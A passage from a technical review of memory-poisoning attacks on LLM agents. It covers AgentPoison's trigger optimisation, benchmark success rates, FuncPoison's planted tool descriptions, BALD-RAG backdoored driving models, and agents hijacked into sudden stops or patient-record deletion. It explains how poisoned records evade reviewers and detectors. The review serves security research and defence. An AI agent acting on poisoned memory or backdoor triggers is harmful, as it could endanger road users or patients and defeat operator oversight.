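| A claim repeated across several inputs | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
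| A false fact that looks worth keeping | Standing policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented account of a past success | Standing policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task that the agent turns into a procedure | Experience to procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The second rate is conditional on the first, so multiplying them gives the share of all attacks that succeeded from start to finish. Averaged across attack types, this share is about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES. Both systems used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves to memory more freely and puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it.

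The invented account of a past success most closely resembles a poisoned record in a driving or health-record agent because it imitates the format of the agent's own past cases. It succeeded from start to finish in about 4 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 26 percent on HERMES. Like HERMES, Agent-Driver and EHRAgent retrieve past cases for every task without first deciding whether to look.

MPBench also shows that the distinction from prompt injection matters for detection. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84.4 percent of the attacks that contained commands or relied on repetition, but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts, past successes or procedures. Attacks in the second group contain no suspicious instruction for a detector to find.

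The study's main limits are that it tested only one model and that the agent did not fetch some of the planted text itself. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers put the text in a labelled block beside the user's question and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetched the same text with its own tools might respond differently.

### How AgentPoison controls what the agent retrieves

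*AgentPoison* set the two standard examples of action hijacking, a driving agent that stops suddenly and a health-record agent that deletes a patient's data. Chen and colleagues attacked Agent-Driver, EHRAgent and a third agent that answers general-knowledge questions with the help of Wikipedia passages. Their attacker has two aims, which extend the earlier formula for choosing an action. If t is the trigger and D′ is the memory after the attacker has added records, the attacker wants

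LLM(q + t, E_K(q + t, D′)) = the target action

LLM(q, E_K(q, D′)) = the correct action

for as many queries q as possible. In other words, the agent should take the target action when the query contains the trigger and behave normally when it does not. Normal behaviour the rest of the time is what would keep an operator from noticing.

The attack therefore requires that the attacker can add records and that the trigger appears in the victim's query. The published success rates come from queries that already contain the trigger, so they do not account for the chance that an attacker gets it there. For EHRAgent, the trigger would have to be part of a clinician's question, and for Agent-Driver, part of a description that the agent's own software writes from sensor data.

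A random phrase would not reliably retrieve the poisoned records, since most of the query would still resemble ordinary cases. Chen and colleagues search by computer for wording that moves the embeddings of altered queries far from those of ordinary queries and close to one another. The keys of the poisoned records contain the same wording, so their embeddings end up in the same otherwise empty region.

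Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, two ordinary records have keys at (3, 4) and (4, 3), and a poisoned record has its key at (−4, 3). A normal query at (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 1 and 0.96 with the ordinary keys and 0 with the poisoned key. If the trigger moves the query to (−3, 4), its similarities to the ordinary keys fall to 0.28 and 0, while its similarity to the poisoned key rises to 0.96, so the agent retrieves the poisoned record only when the trigger is present.

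The wording the attacker searches for must also make the model likely to choose the target action once the poisoned records are in its prompt, and it must read naturally enough to escape filters for garbled text. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can inspect the encoder, or embedder. In their tests, however, wording found with one embedder often worked with others, including an OpenAI model that outsiders can use but not inspect.

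In the poisoned records for EHRAgent and the question-answering agent, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct output with a harmful one. For Agent-Driver, they chose real cases in which the car had been right to stop and added the trigger to the description. The agent could then learn a false association between the trigger and stopping, even though every recorded action was correct. A reviewer who checked only whether each action suited its scene would find nothing wrong.

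The attack needed few poisoned records. Chen and colleagues added 20 to Agent-Driver's memory of about 23,000 records, four to the question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and two to EHRAgent's memory, which they had enlarged by 700 past cases to make the attack harder. They report that poisoned records made up less than 0.1 percent of the total in every case, but two in roughly 700 is nearly 0.3 percent.

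### Three success rates and a measure of normal performance

Chen and colleagues report three success rates, each with its own definition:

- **Retrieval success rate (ASR-r)** is the share of tests in which every retrieved record is poisoned.
- **Action success rate (ASR-a)** is the share of tests with successful poisoned retrieval in which the agent states the target action.
- **Outcome success rate (ASR-t)** is the share of all tests in which the defined harmful result follows.

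The requirement that every retrieved record be poisoned is strict. Chen and colleagues explain that Agent-Driver has an LLM choose one record from a shortlist, so a single good record could defeat the attack. Under this requirement, the EHRAgent tests presumably retrieved no more than two records, because two poisoned records cannot fill the four places for examples in EHRAgent's usual prompt.

For Agent-Driver, the target action is a sudden stop, but the outcome is a planned path that departs from the recorded one by more than a set amount over three seconds. For EHRAgent, the target action is a statement in its reasoning that it will delete a patient's data, and the outcome is a delete command in its code. For the question-answering agent, the outcome is a wrong or unhelpful answer. All of these outcomes can occur without a collision or the loss of a real record.

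A fourth measure, benign accuracy (ACC), is the share of tests without the trigger in which the agent acts correctly. Comparing it with the accuracy of an agent with unpoisoned memory shows how much the attack disrupts normal operation.

Chen and colleagues tested each agent with two models, GPT-3.5 and a version of LLaMA 3, and two types of embedder. The tests used 250 driving scenes, 229 general-knowledge questions and 100 questions about health records. Across all twelve combinations, the retrieval success rate averaged 81.2 percent, the action success rate 59.4 percent and the outcome success rate 62.6 percent. Benign performance fell by an average of 0.74 percent.

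The abstract of the published version of *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate of at least 80 percent on each agent. That number matches the average retrieval rate across agents, but the harmful outcome followed in fewer than two-thirds of tests. The retrieval rate for the question-answering agent averaged only 63.8 percent, and the overall average is above 80 percent only because the rate for EHRAgent was high.

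Accuracy fell in seven of the twelve combinations, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The average loss is 0.74 percentage points only if each rise counts as zero. With the rises included, the average change is just 0.03 points. However, the question-answering agent's accuracy dropped by 4 points in one combination, so an operator could not always expect normal performance to stay the same.

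### Why the rates do not form a simple chain

On average, the outcome rate is 62.6 percent, while the retrieval rate multiplied by the action rate is 48.2 percent. The outcome rate could not exceed that product if the three rates measured successive steps, in which the agent retrieves the poisoned records, then chooses the target action, then causes harm.

The mismatch is clearest in a weaker attack that Chen and colleagues used for comparison. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a method for finding text that makes a model ignore its safety training, and it was not designed to control retrieval. On Agent-Driver with GPT-3.5 and one of the embedders, it achieved full poisoned retrieval in 18.5 percent of tests, and the agent stated the target action in 76.1 percent of those. The product is

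0.185 × 0.761 = 0.141

so both steps succeeded in 14.1 percent of all tests. The outcome rate was 37.8 percent. Even if every one of those sudden stops produced the harmful outcome, at least 23.7 percent of tests must have reached it in some other way.

Partial retrieval is one possible explanation. If the agent retrieves one poisoned record among several good ones, the test does not count towards the retrieval rate, but the model may still follow the poisoned record. Another possible explanation is ordinary planning error, since a path can differ from the recorded one for reasons unrelated to memory. The trigger may also confuse the model directly, because the garbled text that GCG produces in the description of the traffic could spoil a plan even if all the records were sound.

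Two control tests would help distinguish between these explanations: one with no attack, and one with the trigger in the query but only clean records in memory. The paper reports benign accuracy for an unpoisoned agent but no outcome rate without an attack. The available figures suggest that this missing rate could be large. Five attack methods tested on the same driving set-up had retrieval rates from 18.5 to 80.0 percent and outcome rates from 37.8 to 56.8 percent. A straight line fitted to those five results gives an outcome rate of about 32 percent at a retrieval rate of zero. This is a rough extrapolation, and partial retrieval of poisoned records, which the retrieval rate does not count, could account for some of the 32 percent. Still, the 56.8 percent outcome rate should not be attributed entirely to the poisoned records.

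The question-answering agent allows a more direct comparison. Without an attack, it answered incorrectly in 43.8 percent of tests on average. Its average outcome rate under attack was 68.5 percent. If any wrong answer counts as the outcome, as the definition suggests, the attack raised an already high error rate by about 25 percentage points.

EHRAgent is unlikely to write a delete command by accident, so ordinary error is a less convincing explanation for its results. In one combination, the outcome rate was 68.9 percent, although the product of the first two rates was only 7.4 percent. Partial retrieval cannot explain this gap, because retrieval succeeded fully in 96.7 percent of tests. The agent may often have written the delete command without first stating the target action, in which case the action rate understates the danger.

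### The much lower rate in Agent Security Bench

In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found memory poisoning far less effective. They tested agents in ten settings, including autonomous driving and finance, with 13 models. Memory poisoning succeeded in 7.92 percent of tests on average, ranging from 1.85 percent for LLaMA 3 70B to 25.65 percent for LLaMA 3.1 8B. It was the weakest attack in the benchmark. Instructions inserted into the user's request succeeded in 72.68 percent of tests, and instructions hidden in tool output succeeded in 27.55 percent.

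Much of the difference from AgentPoison comes from what the attacker can do. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker cannot inspect the memory or the embedder and does not search for wording that controls retrieval. The poisoned plans enter memory after an injected instruction has misled the agent in an earlier task. The success criterion is also narrower, since the agent has to call the attacker's own tools. However, the attacker is stronger in one respect, because the benchmark lets them add those tools to the agent's toolkit. All the tools are simulated and return fixed text.

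Many of the agents were also poor at their normal tasks. Without an attack, the agents completed 29.46 percent of tasks on average, and six of the 13 models completed fewer than 10 percent. LLaMA 3.1 8B, the model most vulnerable to memory poisoning, completed only 0.75 percent. An agent that can barely use its tools is a poor test of whether an attacker can misuse those tools. But incompetence does not fully explain memory poisoning's low average success rate. Among the four models that completed at least half their tasks, the attack succeeded in 9.3 percent of tests on average, and the highest rate was 19.75 percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

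### Tests on models from 2026

The models in both studies are now old. Researchers have tested memory poisoning on several models from 2026, but mostly in office, banking, travel and household tasks, and not in driving or hospital agents.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on each of 24 systems, which combined GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or MiniMax-M3 with different agent software and memory designs. The harmful instruction persisted in memory in 84.2 percent of cases. In 59.6 percent of those, the agent later retrieved it, followed it and produced the specified harm. The researchers confirmed the harm from the affected service's records. The full attack succeeded in 50.3 percent of all cases.

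These rates can be multiplied because each stage counts only if the earlier ones succeeded, and 84.2 percent of cases multiplied by 59.6 percent gives almost exactly the final figure. Agents recalled the harmful instruction in 76.1 percent of all cases, but it influenced their decisions in only 53.7 percent. More attacks therefore failed because the model disregarded what it had retrieved than failed at storage or at retrieval. With GPT-5.5, a newer model, the full attack still succeeded in 41 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the rest of the system. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case only once per system, so small differences between systems may be chance.

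*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its attack adapts to the system it faces. Against agents with no memory defences, it succeeded in up to 100 percent of tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85 percent with GPT-5-mini. These figures are for the most vulnerable memory designs and show what a persistent attacker might achieve, not how often an average attempt would work.

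Yang and colleagues measured how long a single piece of planted text influences an agent. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna a sequence of tasks, placed the text in the output of one tool, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They did this with five memory systems. In the system with the most frequent retrieval, the agent retrieved some of the planted content in 89.8 percent of later tasks but carried out the attacker's aim in only 21.0 percent. After the researchers refined the text for each memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 9.3 to 46.3 percent of later tasks, depending on the system.

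The attack was considerably weaker when the agent's memory already held around 50 harmless earlier conversations. The agent then carried out the attacker's aim in between 0 and 5.3 percent of later tasks. Most of the reduction came from the planted text having to compete with many more records to be retrieved. AgentPoison's trigger is meant to overcome this competition, so a large memory may offer less protection against an attacker who can control the wording of both the records and the query.

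Even the low rates depend on whether one counts single tasks or sequences of tasks. In the memory system with the 5.3 percent per-task rate, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.2 percent of task sequences. The chance of at least one hijacked action over a period of use is more informative than the per-task rate for a driving agent that plans many times a minute, or a health-record agent that could permanently delete data.

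## Sudden stops and other driving actions steered by memory

The main experiment on this risk is Chen and colleagues' attack on Agent-Driver. They added 20 poisoned records to the agent's published memory of about 23,000 past scenes, then tried to make the car stop suddenly in 250 scenes picked at random from the nuScenes validation set. The poisoned records came from the separate training set, so the agent had no record of the test scenes.

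One version of the agent used GPT-3.5 and a contrastive retriever, an embedder trained to place matching texts close together and unrelated texts far apart. It retrieved only poisoned records in 200 scenes (80.0 percent), and in 137 of those (68.5 percent) it said it would stop suddenly. Its planned path departed from the recorded one by more than a set limit in 142 of all the scenes (56.8 percent). Without the trigger, the agent was 91.1 percent accurate, compared with 91.6 percent with clean memory.

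Chen and colleagues repeated the test with LLaMA 3 and with an end-to-end retriever, which learns jointly with the model that uses its results. They trained both retrievers on Agent-Driver's data because its scene descriptions contain many numbers and don't read like ordinary language.

| Model and retriever | Retrieval success | Action success | Outcome success | Accuracy without trigger (clean memory) |
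|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.1% (91.6%) |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 59.6% | 92.0% (92.7%) |
| LLaMA 3, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 54.7% | 84.0% (83.6%) |
| LLaMA 3, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 82.4% (83.0%) |

LLaMA 3 followed the poisoned records far more readily than GPT-3.5, but its paths were no more likely to be unsafe. Multiplying its retrieval and action rates shows that it retrieved only poisoned records and then announced a sudden stop in 74 to 77 percent of all scenes. Its path exceeded the limit in only 55 to 59 percent, so in at least 18 percent of scenes the agent announced a sudden stop and then planned a path that still counted as safe. One possible reason is that Agent-Driver writes its waypoints in a separate step, which does not have to follow the stated plan. Another is that a stop barely changes the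 path of a car already moving slowly.

The attacker doesn't need many records or exact wording. With a single poisoned record in memory, retrieval succeeded in 62.0 percent of tests on average. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the trigger in the query but left the planted records unchanged, the retrieval rate fell from 80.0 to 66.0 percent and the outcome rate from 56.8 to 49.7 percent. Inserting random letters lowered the retrieval rate further, to 46.9 percent, but the outcome rate was still 45.0 percent. The smaller drop in the outcome rate is another sign that some of the deviations had causes other than full poisoned retrieval.

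### Poisoned records that show a correct stop

An attacker could take an ordinary driving record and replace its action with a sudden stop. Chen and colleagues found such records effective but easy to detect, since anyone who examined one would see a car stopping for no reason. So for Agent-Driver, they added the trigger to records of justified stops.

A record might describe a pedestrian stepping off the kerb eight metres ahead and the car stopping. The pedestrian was there, the stop was right, and the stored trajectory is the one a human driver followed. Only a few extra words in the description are false. A program that compared the trajectory with the human driver's would not reject the record, and neither would the strict selection rule that Xiong and colleagues used. Another 20 stops would not stand out among 23,000 scenes of city driving.

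Newer designs that check records before saving them could have the same weakness. A record of a justified stop could pass every test in Chen, Jia and Zhong's verifier. In their instructions for generating training examples, they also tell the model to look up similar past cases when these would help with planning or a safety judgement, and whether to brake is that kind of decision.

*MemPoison* gives the abrupt stop as an example of what memory poisoning could do, and argues that earlier attacks fail against agents that select what they save. This is a serious objection when the attacker has to go through the agent's own saving process. It applies less to the Agent-Driver experiment, where the attacker avoids the selection step by writing directly to the database.

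The fault in such a record shows up only when the agent retrieves it for the wrong scene. The record describes a pedestrian who is not on the road ahead, and a model that compared the two scenes carefully could detect the mismatch. This may be why GPT-3.5's output did not include a sudden stop in about a third of the scenes where every retrieved record was poisoned. Agent-Driver has another chance to catch the mismatch in its second search stage, but only if the shortlist contains at least one ordinary record.

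### How far the planned path has to stray

In general terms, Chen and colleagues describe the outcome success rate as measuring the final impact on the environment, with a collision as their example. For Agent-Driver, however, they count a test as successful when

(1/T) ∫ ‖planned position − recorded position‖² dt > τ

where T is three seconds and τ is the limit. At each moment, one takes the distance between where the agent plans to be and where the human driver actually was, and squares it. The average of those squares over three seconds must exceed τ, which they describe only as a preset threshold. A swerve or a burst of speed would count as well as a stop.

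A sudden stop adds more to this average when the car is moving faster. If the human driver held a steady 10 m/s (36 km/h), they would cover 30 metres in three seconds. A plan that braked at 8 m/s² would stop after about 6 metres, leaving the two positions about 24 metres apart. At 1 m/s, the same braking would leave them less than 3 metres apart, and if the car was already standing, a stop would change nothing. A distance threshold can therefore miss some needless stops and count some ordinary planning errors as successful attacks.

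Long and Li (2025) later reran AgentPoison on Agent-Driver in *FuncPoison* and also measured the agent without an attack, which helps separate the attack's effects from those ordinary errors. They counted a test as successful if the planned path collided with something or was ever more than a given distance from the human driver's. "Planned collisions" in the table are paths that cross a surrounding object in the recorded scene.

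| Condition | Average deviation | Planned collisions | Collision or more than 3 m off | Collision or more than 6 m off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |

With the 3-metre limit, nearly one scene in six counts as a successful attack even when nobody is attacking. After subtracting the background rate, AgentPoison raises the success rate by 65 percentage points at 3 metres and 48 points at 6 metres. Ordinary planning error therefore cannot explain most of the effect, at least in this version of the test. These figures do not directly correct the 56.8 percent, because the two studies use different criteria. Long and Li also describe AgentPoison as targeting both memory and tool outputs, so their version may differ from the original.

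The collision figures are much lower. Poisoned memory made a planned collision about 14 times as likely, but fewer than 4% of scenes had one. The test is open-loop, so it cannot show whether a driver behind the car would have braked in time.

FuncPoison, the attack that Long and Li introduced, changes the function library rather than memory. The library is the set of software tools that Agent-Driver calls to learn about its surroundings. The model chooses a tool by reading its description, so an attacker who can edit the library plants a tool with a description that the model is likely to favour. The model called the planted tool in 98 percent of cases, compared with 18.3 percent when the description was ordinary. The tool then returns false information, for example that the road is clear when it is not.

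Memory can pass on the error in such an attack even when every stored record is sound. If the false information reaches the memory stage, the agent looks for past cases that resemble a scene that does not exist. Long and Li compared this route with one that fed the false output straight to the planner. The direct route caused more deviations at low thresholds, but its success rate dropped sharply once the threshold exceeded 10 metres. When the false output went through memory or reasoning first, the success rate stayed at around 30 to 40 percent even at thresholds above 20 metres.

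Anyone repairing the system needs to know whether the attack poisoned records in memory or planted a tool in the function library, because restoring one would not fix the other. Long and Li tried eight defences against FuncPoison, mostly warnings and markers in the prompt, and none brought its success rate below 78.7 percent at the 3-metre limit. One of them, placing safe entries in memory in advance, left the rate at 85.2 percent.

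### How a needless stop can cause a crash

A car that stops for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. The basic formula for the distance a car covers while braking from speed v at a constant rate b is

distance = v² / 2b

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, stops in about 56 metres. If the driver behind is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², that driver covers 45 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, or 120 metres in all.

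To avoid a collision, the cars need a gap of about 64 metres. A two-second gap at this speed is 60 metres, so the second car cannot quite stop in time and hits the first at about 24 km/h. With a one-second gap, it hits the first car while that car is still moving, at a speed difference of about 54 km/h.

For these reaction and braking figures, the gap needed at any speed is

gap = 1.5v + v²/12 − v²/16 = 1.5v + v²/48

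Dividing by v gives the safe gap in seconds, 1.5 + v/48, which grows with speed. A two-second gap is enough only up to 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h.

| Speed of both cars | First car stops in | Second car needs | Gap needed | With a one-second gap | With a two-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 23 m | 17 m | Impact at 33 km/h | Stops with 3 m to spare |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 63 m | 38 m | Impact at 49 km/h | Stops with 2 m to spare |
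| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 120 m | 64 m | Impact at 54 km/h | Impact at 24 km/h |

The following driver's attention affects the gap needed more than the brakes do. If that driver takes 2.5 seconds to react instead of 1.5, the gap needed at 30 m/s rises from 64 to 94 metres, or more than three seconds. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the 1.5-second reaction time, so two seconds is enough at any speed.

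How hard the first car brakes makes an even larger difference. If it slows at 3 m/s² instead of 8, the driver behind, still reacting after 1.5 seconds and braking at up to 6 m/s², closes the gap by less than 7 metres before matching its speed. An unnecessary but gentle slowdown would be mostly a nuisance, while an unnecessary emergency stop could injure people. The published attack results do not separate the two, since both can make a path exceed the deviation limit.

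This calculation is simplified and uses assumed values. Real drivers' reactions vary, wet roads lengthen stopping distances, and a driver who sees no obstacle ahead may take longer to realize that the car in front is stopping. Many newer cars brake automatically, which would help. But the calculation shows that a hijacked stop can cause a crash even when the driver behind keeps the recommended two-second gap.

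### When stopping is the right fallback

Stopping is the right response when the danger is ahead or in the car itself, such as a pedestrian in the lane, a blocked road or a failed sensor, but not every time the agent is uncertain. At low speed, stopping has little downside, and a stopped car gives its passengers or a remote operator time to take over.

But a stationary car is safe only if it is in a safe place. On a fast road, it is usually better to slow gradually, switch on the hazard lights and leave the traffic lane before stopping. Stopping on a railway crossing puts the car in more danger. The choice of fallback depends on the car's speed, the traffic behind it and where it would come to rest, which can't be determined from a record of a stop somewhere else.

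US regulators have investigated this hazard in real vehicles. In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to The Independent's *US opens probe of Cruise robotaxi braking, clogging traffic*, the agency had received three reports of Cruise cars braking so hard that vehicles behind hit them. Those cars had safety drivers on board, and the agency had no reports of injuries. It also had several reports of cars without safety drivers stopping in San Francisco traffic, where they blocked lanes and may have stranded their passengers.

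NHTSA also contacted Tesla in June 2025 about videos from the first weekend of its robotaxi trial in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) describes one in which a car stops suddenly twice in the middle of the road, possibly in response to the flashing lights of police cars. If so, the car reacted to real lights but misjudged how to respond, much as an agent might when it applies a past case that does not fit.

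Floodwater is a bad place to stop. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo, another robotaxi company, suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities after online videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. A month earlier, one of its cars, with nobody inside, had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio at roughly 40 miles per hour. That car should have stopped before the water, but stopping can be the wrong action once a car is in it.

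Making cars less likely to stop would create the opposite danger. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA later opened a further inquiry because most of the known incidents had happened after the recall update. A safeguard against hijacked stops must not block a stop that the law or the situation requires.

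These incidents show that unexpected braking can lead to rear-end collisions even with a safety driver on board, and that a car that stays where it stopped can also become a hazard. As officials and companies have described the incidents, memory caused none of them. They are also not evidence that anyone has hijacked a car on a public road.

### Why a collision check can accept the stop

Chen and colleagues consider their average outcome rate very high, given that the agents they attacked have built-in safety filters. But Agent-Driver's collision check does little to prevent a sudden stop, because a car that stops before reaching anything ahead of it easily passes the check.

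A simple forward-collision check has the same blind spot. Many such checks use the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead / closing speed

If a car is 50 metres behind another and travelling 5 m/s faster, the time to collision is 10 seconds. Braking reduces the closing speed, so the time grows, and once the car is slower than the vehicle ahead, there is no predicted collision. By this measure, braking harder always looks safer, and a full stop looks safest.

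A check that covers only the road ahead misses the danger from behind. In the earlier example with a 60-metre gap at 30 m/s, the second car is about 45 metres behind after two seconds and closing at 13 m/s, so its time to collision has fallen to about 3.4 seconds. Limiting how hard the car may brake would not solve this either, because the agent needs the same hard braking when a child runs into the road. The agent lacks an independent test of whether there is a reason to brake, which a later section discusses.

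### One false memory and a slower car

Memory can also change how a car drives without causing any sudden movement. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, tested a design with two LLM agents. A personal agent talks to the passenger and keeps a long-term memory of their preferences and circumstances. A driving strategy agent turns the passenger's wishes into proposals such as a target speed. Before a proposal reaches the controls, fixed rules check whether it could cause a collision, involves excessive or suddenly changing acceleration, suits the shape of the road and complies with traffic law.

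Eslami and Yu planted one false entry in the personal agent's memory, recording a minor fault that limited the car to about 45 km/h. They tested eight driving scenarios, some routine and some urgent, using Llama 3.1. The attack lowered target speeds from between 80 and 90 km/h to between 30 and 60 km/h. In one scenario, the target fell from 80 to 40 km/h although the driver's request had not changed. The lower speeds passed the safety check because they were physically safe.

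The false entry is a plain statement about the car, unlike Agent-Driver's poisoned records, which are past cases for the agent to imitate. The agents accepted it as evidence without asking for a fault code or a sensor reading. Some of their new target speeds were well below 45 km/h and others were above it, so they did not treat the entry as an exact limit. It seems to have made them more cautious in general, so its effect is hard to predict from its wording.

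Slow driving is less dangerous than a sudden stop, though not harmless. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who brakes as in the earlier calculation needs to start reacting about 27 metres behind a car doing 40 km/h to avoid hitting it, and about 75 metres behind a stationary one. But a false memory of a fault can slow every journey until somebody finds the memory, whereas AgentPoison works only when the trigger is present.

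The same safety check also let through false information that did not come from memory. In a second test, Eslami and Yu gave the driving strategy agent false messages from roadside equipment about lower speed limits or local restrictions. One target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, and another, on a residential road, fell from 45 to 9 km/h. They point out that if a vehicle logs such messages or uses them to update its picture of past preferences, the messages can keep influencing it after the attack ends.

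The evidence is limited to target speeds in a few scenarios with one model. Eslami and Yu leave tests in simulated traffic, and attacks that pass through several layers of the vehicle, to future work. Their result is evidence that a rule-based check can miss a false reason for driving slowly, but they did not estimate how many collisions would follow.

### Lane changes triggered by a retrieved record

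The attacks so far make the car slow down or stop. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, used retrieved records to make driving models change lanes wrongly or accelerate towards an obstacle. Their framework is called BALD, and one of its three attacks, BALD-RAG, works through memory. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for adding retrieved text to a model's prompt.)

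In a BALD-RAG attack, the attacker first trains a model on driving tasks, including examples that teach it to act harmfully whenever certain words appear in a demonstration. The attacker then publishes the model online, where a developer might choose it because it drives well. The attacker also plants a few records in the agent's memory. Each record describes a distinctive traffic scene and is correct except that it contains those words. When the car meets a similar scene, the agent retrieves the record, and the words trigger the harmful behaviour.

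In BALD-RAG, the query can be completely ordinary because the trigger words arrive with the retrieved record. This avoids one of AgentPoison's main difficulties, which is getting the trigger into a description that the car's own software writes. However, the victim has to use a model that the attacker has trained. The attack needs both the planted records and the tampered model, which also makes the cause harder to find.

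Jiao and colleagues tested lane choice in HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator. The model reads a description of the surrounding traffic and picks a lane by rules such as choosing the one with the longest time to collision. With poisoned records in memory, GPT-3.5 made the attacker's choice in 100 percent of tests, LLaMA 2 in 96.8 percent and PaLM 2 in 95.2 percent. Without the trigger words, all three chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 with retrieval but no extra training chose correctly only 77.4 percent of the time, so a developer comparing models would have had good reason to prefer the compromised one.

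The attack succeeded much less often on a set of street scenes, where the target action was to drive into an obstacle. It worked in 11 of 31 scenes (35.5 percent). The agent retrieved a poisoned record in those 11 scenes, and the attack worked every time it did. The planted records for the motorway tests described a rare and very specific scene, and the retriever found them reliably. For the street tests, they described a common object in the road, and ordinary records often matched better. The success rate was the same with every model because a separate embedder did the searching.

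Both sets of results come from conditions that favoured the attacks. In the street tests, three of only 28 records in memory were poisoned, compared with 20 of about 23,000 for Agent-Driver. Jiao and colleagues generated the scenes in the CARLA simulator and had GPT-4 describe them. The success rates are based on the model's decisions, not on crashes.

Correct records gave some protection, but only with certain models. When Jiao and colleagues added two correct records alongside one poisoned record, the compromised PaLM 2 mostly returned to correct decisions. The compromised GPT-3.5 still followed the attacker almost every time, even with ten correct records. Retrieving several records therefore does not necessarily make an agent safer if someone has also tampered with its model.

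Jiao and colleagues also found evidence that poisoned examples alone are a weaker threat to models with proper driving training. They tried BadChain, an earlier attack that plants misleading examples in the prompt, on models whose extra training was clean. It succeeded in 5.6 to 48.4 percent of the motorway tests, depending on the model, and in 10 to 26 percent of the street tests. This is consistent with the results for Agent-Driver, whose specially trained planner did not always write a path that followed the stated decision to stop.

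### What a closed-loop test would add

None of these attack studies measured what happens when traffic responds to a hijacked car. The 2026 closed-loop tests of driving memory, by Guo and colleagues and by Jia and Li, used records nobody had tampered with. Even so, Jia and Li's overcautious agent ran out of time on some drives, which shows that excessive caution can last through a whole drive, not just a single plan.

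Above all, an open-loop test cannot measure how long a hijacked stop lasts. A driving agent replans many times during a journey. If the trigger appeared in only one description and the agent replanned half a second later, a car braking at 8 m/s² would lose 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h, before carrying on. The driver behind would be startled but would probably avoid a crash. If the trigger stayed in the description for four seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at the same rate would stop completely.

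Retrieved memories could also keep the car stopped after the trigger has gone. In its original form, Agent-Driver shortlists past scenes by the car's own speed, goal and recent path. Once the car has stopped, the closest matches are likely to be other scenes in which the car was stationary, and many of those will show it staying still. Whether the agent then moves off would depend on how well it recognizes that the road ahead is clear. Finding out would require a closed-loop test with vehicles behind the car. The test should measure rear-end collisions, time spent stationary and deviation from a recorded path.

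The design of the memory would also affect the result. XMind consults past cases only when a nearby vehicle poses enough risk. On an empty road, it should therefore never retrieve a record of a stop. In heavy traffic, where a sudden stop is most dangerous, nearby vehicles would often pose enough risk for XMind to retrieve the record.

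## Deleting patient records

Deleting a health record can cause harm for as long as the record is missing, because a doctor who cannot see an allergy or a current prescription may order a drug that the patient should not have. Chen and colleagues chose deletion as the target action for EHRAgent, and their experiment is the main evidence that records retrieved from memory can lead a health-record agent towards deletion.

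EHRAgent normally starts with only four past cases in its memory. Almost every attack method worked against a memory that small, so Chen and colleagues added 700 cases before planting two poisoned records, about 0.29 percent of the total.

The size of the memory matters because EHRAgent retrieves only the four most similar records as examples for its prompt. If the memory held four other records, a poisoned record would enter the prompt unless it was the least similar of the five to the question. An agent newly deployed at a hospital would be similarly vulnerable because it would have few records in memory.

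Chen and colleagues also replaced EHRAgent's edit-distance search with two ready-made embedders, one contrastive and one end-to-end. A short trigger can move an embedding a long way, but it changes the edit distance by only a few characters. The results therefore don't directly apply to EHRAgent as Shi and colleagues published it.

| Model and retriever | Retrieval success | Action success | Outcome success | Accuracy without trigger (clean memory) |
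|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 72.9% (73.0%) |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 97.9% | 91.7% | 53.7% | 74.8% (71.6%) |
| LLaMA 3, contrastive | 100.0% | 21.5% | 65.6% | 41.0% (37.7%) |
| LLaMA 3, end-to-end | 96.7% | 7.7% | 68.9% | 34.4% (32.8%) |

Retrieval almost never failed, and 54 to 69 percent of the tests ended with a delete command, depending on the model and retriever. With LLaMA 3, the agent wrote that command more often than it answered an ordinary question correctly. This makes sense because the model has to find and combine the right tables to answer a question, whereas the delete command is probably much the same each time and is already in the prompt's examples.

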